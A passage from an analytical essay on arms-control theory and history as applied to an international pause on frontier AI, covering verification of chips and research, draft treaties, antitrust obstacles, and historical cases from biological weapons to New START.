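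These dates are not forecasts. Gan says he has no evidence for the values he gives to survival and control, and his cost of monitoring is illustrative. He assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and leaves out the secrets they might learn. He also treats overtaking the leader's frozen technology as decisive, even though in one of his simulations the overtaken leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first.

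More generally, the response window can shrink while both countries comply, because unused capacity to cheat keeps growing. This is a problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035. Limits on new chips would make the window shrink more slowly. In Gan's model, the agreement would end at month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six.

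### Waiting for the other to stop

A pause also requires rivals to stop. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why two companies in this position might keep going. In their model, better technology brings a company more profit but raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Each company can stop permanently. If each immediately sees when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level. A company that reaches that level can safely stop first, because it knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

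If news that a rival has stopped travels slowly enough, both companies may race until disaster strikes. Faster news generally helps, but Fudenberg and Koh find an exception when each company is only moderately confident that its rival is rational. A company that keeps racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped gains a lead but risks disaster in the meantime. That risk is smaller if proof takes a month rather than a year, so faster news may lead each company to wait for the other to stop first. Better monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop at first, then make one possible again once detection is fast enough for a company that stops to expect a quick response.

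The model does not show where real monitoring would fall in this range, but it suggests that negotiators should not rely on one side to go first. Both sides could instead slow down in small, matching steps, much as Oye's buyer and seller split up their oil deal.

Companies can also slow down without stopping for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can change speed at any time and risk disaster only when their technology gets ahead of safety research. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high they keep pace with safety research without any treaty. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

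In a simple case, suppose that two companies would each increase their profits by 20 per cent a year if both raced, and by 10 per cent if both developed AI only as fast as safety research allowed. Both would do better at the slower pace if racing carried a risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year. Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive because companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

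This restraint is harder to sustain when companies can make progress in secret. If a company can use a new model internally for months without its rival knowing, it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. Checks that begin only at a model's release would not cover this period.

### An agreement that is easy to leave

The kind of agreement negotiators choose can affect how much a cheater gains. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend asking which agreement would least improve the first defector's chance of winning the AI race. They compare two designs, one in which chips report how their owners use them and another in which chips block forbidden work.

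Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report would probably be more stable than chips that enforce restrictions. If a country found a way around enforced restrictions, it could race ahead while its rival's chips remained locked. With chips that only report, the rival could respond as soon as it saw the breach. But the reporting design would also leave both countries able to start a dangerous race almost overnight, so it would work badly if a few hours' lead could be decisive.

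They estimate how large a lead an agreement could withstand. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first defector has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the figure falls to 56 per cent, only slightly better than even odds. As in Carlsmith's example, the result depends heavily on how much a government wants to dominate.

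### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty to prevent it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt the development of more capable AI for as long as necessary, potentially decades, but people could keep using existing models.

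The treaty would cap the total number of calculations used to train a model at 10²⁴, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At typical efficiency, they would take roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations but less than three weeks to reach 10²².

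The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and could fall below both limits. A single breakthrough could make this happen sooner.

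Inspectors would look for banned research by interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and checking that approved training runs used only known methods. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If a country cheated or stayed outside the treaty, members could start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and go as far as disrupting its AI projects.

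The draft treaty leaves existing chips in use, so a country that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden run quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but people would lose the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues accepted the shorter warning so that governments might agree to the treaty. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign it and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

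### What inspectors could count and what they could miss

AI chips are fairly easy to track when they are new. Carlsmith notes that a few companies, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML, dominate the supply chain. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and check that it reached a registered site. To find older chips, governments would need sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. A government could hide chips and report them as lost in transit.

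Large data centres are hard to conceal because of their buildings, power lines and cooling systems. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one. To find out, inspectors might need records of how the chips are connected and what work they do. Daley warns that these records could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support military work. The other side could store the records and use better AI to learn more from them later.

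This is another form of the trade-off between transparency and security, and Daley thinks better technology could make it worse. A country that fears what analysts might infer from its data will release less of it. The other side will then be less sure that the country is complying and may demand more access.

Specialised hardware might let the owners of AI chips prove compliance without revealing the details of their work. Aarne and Petrie describe a small processor, sealed in with each chip, that would confirm how the owner had used it. Rival governments would have to trust the processor's design. They could develop it together, or each side could supply its own processor and have the chip shut down if the two processors gave different results.

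Inspectors would also need to watch the factories and take some finished chips apart. If they examined one chip in a thousand and a cheat had altered a thousand chips, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. That would be more than enough to deter cheating in Gan's example, provided they found the altered chip in time. But altering even one chip might be enough to steal a model from the protected system, and the seals would not help with older chips that lacked them.

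Until such hardware is ready, inspectors would have to work inside the data centres. They could notice new equipment or question a suspicious run at once, which yearly visits would not allow. The companies would face delays and the risk of spying, and the inspectors would still see only the sites they knew about. METR's staff already have broad access inside Anthropic, but the company agreed to this and no rival government relies on their findings.

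Research on algorithms would be the hardest activity to check. Carlsmith estimates that if the leader paused and algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a rival with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips for experiments, but automated research could speed it up. The surveillance needed to rule out secret research could become a tool of oppression. Carlsmith therefore thinks a pause of a few years is more feasible than one lasting decades.

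The parties would also need a way to end the pause. A country that wanted to resume would have to show its next model was safe, and reviewers might need its most valuable technical secrets to judge this. A national regulator can keep one company's secrets from its competitors, but the United States would be reluctant to show such secrets to a body with Chinese staff. If the secrets leaked, they could help illicit projects and shorten the time everyone else could safely wait.

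Technical experts cannot decide by themselves how much checking is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from science alone. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones inspectors would have had to check.

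### What the companies have offered

In June 2026, Anthropic published its terms for a pause. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's products and systems.

Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes a passage in which Anthropic also wanted assurance that a bad actor could not use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic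 Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the plan "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

These conditions fit a stag hunt. But a company that wanted to continue development could make the same offer without giving anything up, since nobody can yet meet the conditions. Spending money on verification, or letting inspectors in before rivals do, would be better evidence of its intentions.

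Support has since spread. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed "for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics called the signatories naive about China and asked why companies wanted Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves.

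### A pause that might be illegal

American companies have a legal reason to hesitate before agreeing to a pause, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without asking whether the competitors had a good reason. A court could see a pause this way, since rivals would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products.

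Safety might not be an accepted defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is great and would fall mostly on outsiders, but a company could spend years in court before finding out. If it lost, it might owe three times the damage it caused.

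The features that make a pause credible also increase the antitrust risk. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, but its rivals can't be sure it won't resume. A written commitment with inspections and penalties would reassure them, but it would also give a plaintiff clear evidence of an agreement. Companies could reduce the risk by each hiring the same independent auditor, though a court might still see a joint restriction if one company's failed test obliged the others to stop.

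The uncertainty can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. By June 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a court could weigh the benefits of a pause against its harm to competition. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

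A law requiring developers to stop at certain danger levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Felstead saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon. Governments could use such laws to carry out a treaty, but without a treaty, a national law would leave foreign rivals free to continue.

### Capping capability

Developers could also agree to cap their models' capabilities instead of stopping altogether. They would need a measure of capability that every side accepted. One possibility is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

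A limit on how well a model predicts text has some appeal for verification because perplexity is a single number that an assessor with access to the model could measure without seeing how the company trained it. The limit might also help keep the model's reasoning readable, since reasoning tends to become less readable as prediction improves.

But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable, and a company could game the measure. It might, for example, make its model worse at predicting the test texts without making it worse at programming. It could also rely more on training by trial and error, so that its model improved at difficult tasks while staying within the limit.

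A limit on the calculations used to train a model has a similar weakness. Daley notes that some models can gain new abilities by spending more time on a problem, without another training run. In either case, a company could gain much of what it wanted from cheating without breaking the rule, and inspectors would have no breach to report. The parties would have to revise the limits often, reopening negotiations each time.

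## What the cases share, and whether easy agreements achieve anything

The cases differ in how much a party gains by cheating, how easily others can check, and how badly a complying party suffers when another cheats.

| Case | Gain from cheating | Ease of checking | Exposure | Outcome | Reason for the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for the United States, larger in Soviet eyes | Hard | Low for nuclear powers | The Soviet Union broke the treaty for about 20 years | The same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and the treaty has no inspectors |
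| Chemical weapons | Small for most modern armies, large for Assad's Syria | Easy for declared stocks, hard for hidden ones | Low for troops with masks | Countries destroyed 72,304 tonnes, but Syria went on using gas | Gas does little to protected troops but kills families in cellars |
| Missile defences | Small against a large arsenal | Easy | Low | The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left | A warhead cost less than the interceptors needed to stop it |
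| CFCs | Small for most governments, larger for some firms | Easy but slow | Low | Countries almost ended production, and China curbed a large breach | Firms found substitutes, and instruments can measure CFCs in the air |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests | Small after a first success | Very easy | Low | No known test since 2021, but Russia, China and India have made no pledge | Radars can trace the debris to its source |
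| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Small in 1967, larger now | Easy for launches, hard for payloads | Low in 1967, higher now | No known breach, but Russia may be preparing one | One bomb could now disable thousands of satellites |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Small for a country that can retaliate later | Almost impossible | Low | The United States and China endorsed it in 2024, but nobody can tell whether they comply | Hidden submarines make speed less important |
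| Autonomous weapons | Large | Very hard | High | No treaty | Jamming defeats drones that need a radio link |
| Training of written reasoning | Small | Hard without access to the training | Low | A loose norm, with one known accident | A company that breaks the norm weakens its own safeguard |
| Frontier AI development | Disputed, possibly very large | Fairly easy for new chips, very hard for research | High | No agreement | The winner might dominate the world or lose control of its AI |

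The cases at the extremes best fit the claim that governments cooperate on restraint when cheating gains little and can be checked. Cheating on the agreements on missile defences and CFCs gained little, and others could detect it. The agreements lasted for decades, and the parties found and largely reversed the main breaches. With autonomous weapons and frontier AI, a government that held back would be highly exposed if others cheated, and compliance is hard to check. Governments have agreed no binding limits on either.

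Governments have also accepted restraint on germ weapons and nuclear launches even though nobody could check compliance. A small gain from cheating may therefore be enough to make an agreement possible, but it does not ensure compliance, because governments can disagree about how small the gain is.

Anti-satellite tests fit the claim least well. Cheating gains little and is very easy to detect, yet three of the four countries that have carried out such tests object to the terms on offer and will not promise to stop.

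These grades are also open to bias. Anyone who grades the cases knows how they ended, and may call the gain from cheating small because nobody seems to have taken it. None of the ten cases clearly combines a large gain with easy checking, so we cannot tell from them whether easy checking can sustain restraint when the gain is large.

### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

The naval treaties between the world wars come closer to such a test. A few extra battleships could have changed the balance of power in an ocean, yet the main naval powers agreed in 1922 and 1930 to limit their large warships without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could report on them. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new foreign battleship before long.

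The parties did cheat on size. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that the Japanese cruiser Atago and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about. Downs and colleagues also list the giant battleship Yamato, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaties. Easy checking helped sustain a high-stakes agreement for about 14 years, but it could not stop a country from openly leaving.

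The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave countries a large reserve of trained men. Inspectors could have helped, since even the French accepted that Allied supervision of German disarmament after 1919 had worked. But Britain did not want anyone to inspect its own forces, because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and the promise would have lost its value if inspectors had revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard".

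Iraq faced a more personal version of this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors with unlimited access could have confirmed the suspension. But the office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspections of his palaces could have revealed how to reach him. American leaders took his refusals to allow full access as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

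Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off between transparency and security. They may be too confident, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for proof that he had disarmed.

During the Cold War, negotiators sometimes found inspections that both sides could accept. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors checking a ban on medium-range missiles be allowed to go anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and the Americans later decided they could not accept their own proposal either. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 instead limited the closest monitoring to one missile factory on each side. A sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

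Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off was common in the largest arms races, though it may not explain all of that spending.

### Orchestras that play easy music

Downs and colleagues cite the naval violations in arguing more broadly that good compliance is little reason for comfort. By the early 1990s, scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes had found that countries usually obey their treaties even when nobody punishes breaches. They blamed most failures on unclear wording, a lack of means or events outside a government's control. They recommended technical help, openness and better ways to settle disputes, and saw little use for penalties.

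Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect the parties to break.

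A good compliance record may therefore show only that a treaty requires little. Downs and colleagues use the term "depth of cooperation" for how far an agreement makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it.

They use a model of trade to explain why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent face a prisoner's dilemma over cutting it. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for several periods. Deeper cuts make the treaty more valuable, but the gain from cheating grows faster than that value.

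With a discount factor of 0.95, a 5 per cent cut needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating, and the deepest cut that even endless punishment can support is 37.19 per cent. Each period of punishment lowers the cheat's payoff by R − P, discounted for the delay. Two periods therefore lower it by about 1.9 times R − P (0.95 + 0.95²), and endless punishment lowers it by 19 times R − P. At a cut of 37.19 per cent, the gain from cheating for one period equals that maximum penalty. Any deeper treaty would fail because the gain would exceed the penalty.

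Downs and colleagues draw some of their evidence from arms control. The 1972 agreement on long-range missiles let the Soviet Union finish the land-based launchers it was building, while the United States was building none. SALT II, signed in 1979, required some cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They are just as sceptical of the Montreal Protocol, because most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it.

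The link between depth and enforcement is clearer in trade. Under the earlier world trade agreement, a country accused of breaking the rules could block a ruling against it, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to remove many more trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where members can block a ruling only by consensus. They evidently thought a deeper agreement needed stronger penalties.

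Several of the successes in the table look shallow by this standard. Nixon had given up germ weapons before the treaty, Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons, and none of the 37 countries that joined the American pledge on anti-satellite tests had ever carried one out.

### Only where nobody needs it?

The strategist Colin Gray went further, often saying that arms control works best when needed least. Trachtenberg (2025) restates the argument in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. Countries that share political goals can easily agree to limit their weapons, but they have no need to. The United States, for example, does not want an arms treaty with Britain. It might want one with a rival, but the conflict that makes the treaty desirable also makes it impossible to conclude or unlikely to help.

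Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, thinks this describes Russia and China today. He argues that the United States wants stability, while the other two want to overturn the existing order and are building up their militaries to do so. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a study by the American defence think tank CSBA, gives Gray's view some historical support. It observes that the United States and Russia found it relatively easy to cap and reduce their strategic weapons once the Soviet Union had collapsed.

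The INF Treaty is harder to explain on Gray's view. The superpowers were still rivals when they signed it in 1987, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the superpowers negotiated the treaty while the Krasnoyarsk radar and other Soviet violations remained unresolved. They argue that governments have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. But relations were already improving by the time of the signing, so the treaty does not show what two governments could agree to at the height of their hostility.

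Trachtenberg also cites the ABM Treaty because the Soviet Union greatly expanded its force of large missiles after signing it, but that treaty limited only defences. The expansion shows how little the companion agreement on offensive weapons required, which supports Downs and colleagues better than it supports Gray.

As Schelling argued, rivals can make a deal without sharing goals, as long as each prefers mutual restraint to an arms race. If China expects to gain from a race, it will not accept limits under any inspection system, and Trachtenberg will be right about China. But even if China wants to change who leads the world, it may not expect to gain from a race.

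### How much an easy agreement can do

The argument about depth depends on cheating becoming more tempting as an agreement requires more. That happens in the tariff game, but not in every game. In the stag hunt, each party cheats only if it expects the other to. An agreement that makes both confident the other will cooperate changes what they do and raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3, without any need for punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer in practice than game theorists assume.

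A small gain for each party can therefore coexist with a large shared benefit. The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example, though its later form is better evidence than the original. When Downs and colleagues wrote in 1996, developing countries still had 14 years to stop making CFCs. The treaty eventually required far more than the early cuts that companies had been willing to make anyway. It relied on trade restrictions and payments to achieve this, as the argument by Downs and colleagues would predict.

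Good design can make a demanding rule easier to enforce. From 1954, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but nobody saw the discharges, and ships released between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that tankers would no longer need to pump oily water overboard. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly every owner installed them. Port officials could check a ship's equipment and certificate, and a day's detention cost the owner about $20,000.

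A plan to clean up the Mediterranean is a good example of an easy agreement that achieved almost nothing. Governments reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and even what remained had no enforcement. Pollution increased, and Downs and colleagues call the plan an embarrassing failure.

An early agreement can also establish restraint before the gain from cheating grows. The superpowers gave up little when they banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, and Russia would now have to break a treaty to deploy one. That may make deployment politically harder, but Russia still appears to be preparing for it. The United States did not have to break the ABM Treaty, because it could withdraw with six months' notice. Restraint lasts better when reversing it takes physical work, since a country that has destroyed its nerve gas and the plants that made it cannot rearm quickly.

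The evidence is mixed on whether easy agreements lead to harder ones. Trade negotiators built deeper agreements on earlier ones. In arms control, the commission created by the ABM Treaty became a model for later agreements. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions together at each other's test sites. The two governments then agreed on better ways to check a 1974 limit on underground tests, and ratified the limit in 1990.

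The first round of talks on medium-range missiles failed even though it followed a decade of easier agreements. The second succeeded partly because Soviet leaders had changed their minds about secrecy. According to Coe and Vaynman, they had concluded that their generals were using it mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Biological Weapons Convention is a clearer failure. It still has no inspectors after more than fifty years, and the visits that Russia, Britain and the United States arranged in the 1990s soon stopped. Practice at inspection seems to help governments that already want to inspect each other, but there is little sign that an agreement without inspectors makes governments want them.

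### Agreeing on the terms

Negotiators must settle the terms of an agreement before anyone can comply with it or cheat. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that theorists who treat cooperation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma leave out this stage. Fearon agrees that patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, but shows that it can also make one harder to reach.

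Suppose two countries can choose between two treaties. Compared with no treaty, each gains 6 points a year from the treaty it prefers and 5 from the other. Each may hold out, hoping the other will give in first. If they discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the extra point a year is worth 10 points today, and in the slowest outcome of Fearon's model they take an average of one year to agree. If they discount by only 5 per cent, the extra point a year is worth 20 points today and the average delay doubles. This version of the model does not let them split the difference, which could shorten the delay.

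Fearon's model also predicts that governments will bargain seriously only when they expect they can enforce the result. Historians who study serious negotiations will therefore see many arguments about terms and few about cheating, even if the fear of cheating prevented most negotiations from starting. The dispute over anti-satellite weapons looks like an argument about terms.

Domestic politics can change the prospects for an agreement even when weapons and sensors stay the same. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) examines about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713 and finds that political upheaval can make them more likely. Governments that trusted each other become less sure of that trust and put their informal understandings in writing, usually with light monitoring. Governments that expected each other to cheat begin to wonder whether a deal might work, and try one with strict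 monitoring.

The INF Treaty followed the second path. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers argued in his Miami hotel room about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, officials had been studying how scandal and election losses had weakened Reagan. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. Checking is still important in her account because it lets a government test a rival it does not trust.

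### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Albertson 2026, *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?*, a podcast with one of the treaty's American negotiators). It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, and CSIS's *Should the United States Extend New START Limits?* describes its verification as really intrusive. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the checks in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. New START scored about 57, second only to the 1991 START treaty, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19.

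The four agreements with the highest scores have all expired or collapsed, despite their strong checks. The checks also depended on politics. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

The limits could end without either side being caught cheating. According to the Quincy Institute, President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to them for another year. President Trump said in January, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement with more countries. Trump's response resembles Fearon's account of a party that gives up an available deal in the hope of a better one. Putin's offer seems to conflict with Trachtenberg's view that Moscow has no interest in mutual restraint, although it may have been partly for show.

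Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). That statement set no limits on weapons.

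### Measuring a gain that nobody took

The claim about restraint and the objection to it both depend on what would have happened otherwise. The gain from cheating is what a party would have won by breaking an agreement it kept, and an agreement's depth is how far the party's behavior differs from what it would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating that behavior without an agreement from the situation when the parties signed, or from the trend before that, but admit that both estimates are crude.

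Technologies that governments and companies abandoned show how misleading the record can be. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Governments also abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

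Some of these projects were impractical or too expensive, but others ended because of bureaucratic rivalry, political upheaval, treaty commitments or real concern about the risks. Maas warns that people often conclude in hindsight that such projects were never worth much, because they assume a government would have raced ahead if it had seen any chance of success. People also forget weapons that nobody built, so the historical record probably contains too few cases of restraint.

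A technology can even go unused for no good reason. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Anyone who inferred from the lack of sawmills that they offered little profit would have been badly mistaken.

Documents written before an agreement are a better guide, because the writers did not yet know the outcome. The Pentagon's request for 12 missile-defence sites shows that some officials expected to gain from a weapon that the ABM Treaty then restricted. But such documents record only what people hoped to gain, and the Soviet Union spent twenty years cheating with its germ programme for an advantage that may never have existed.
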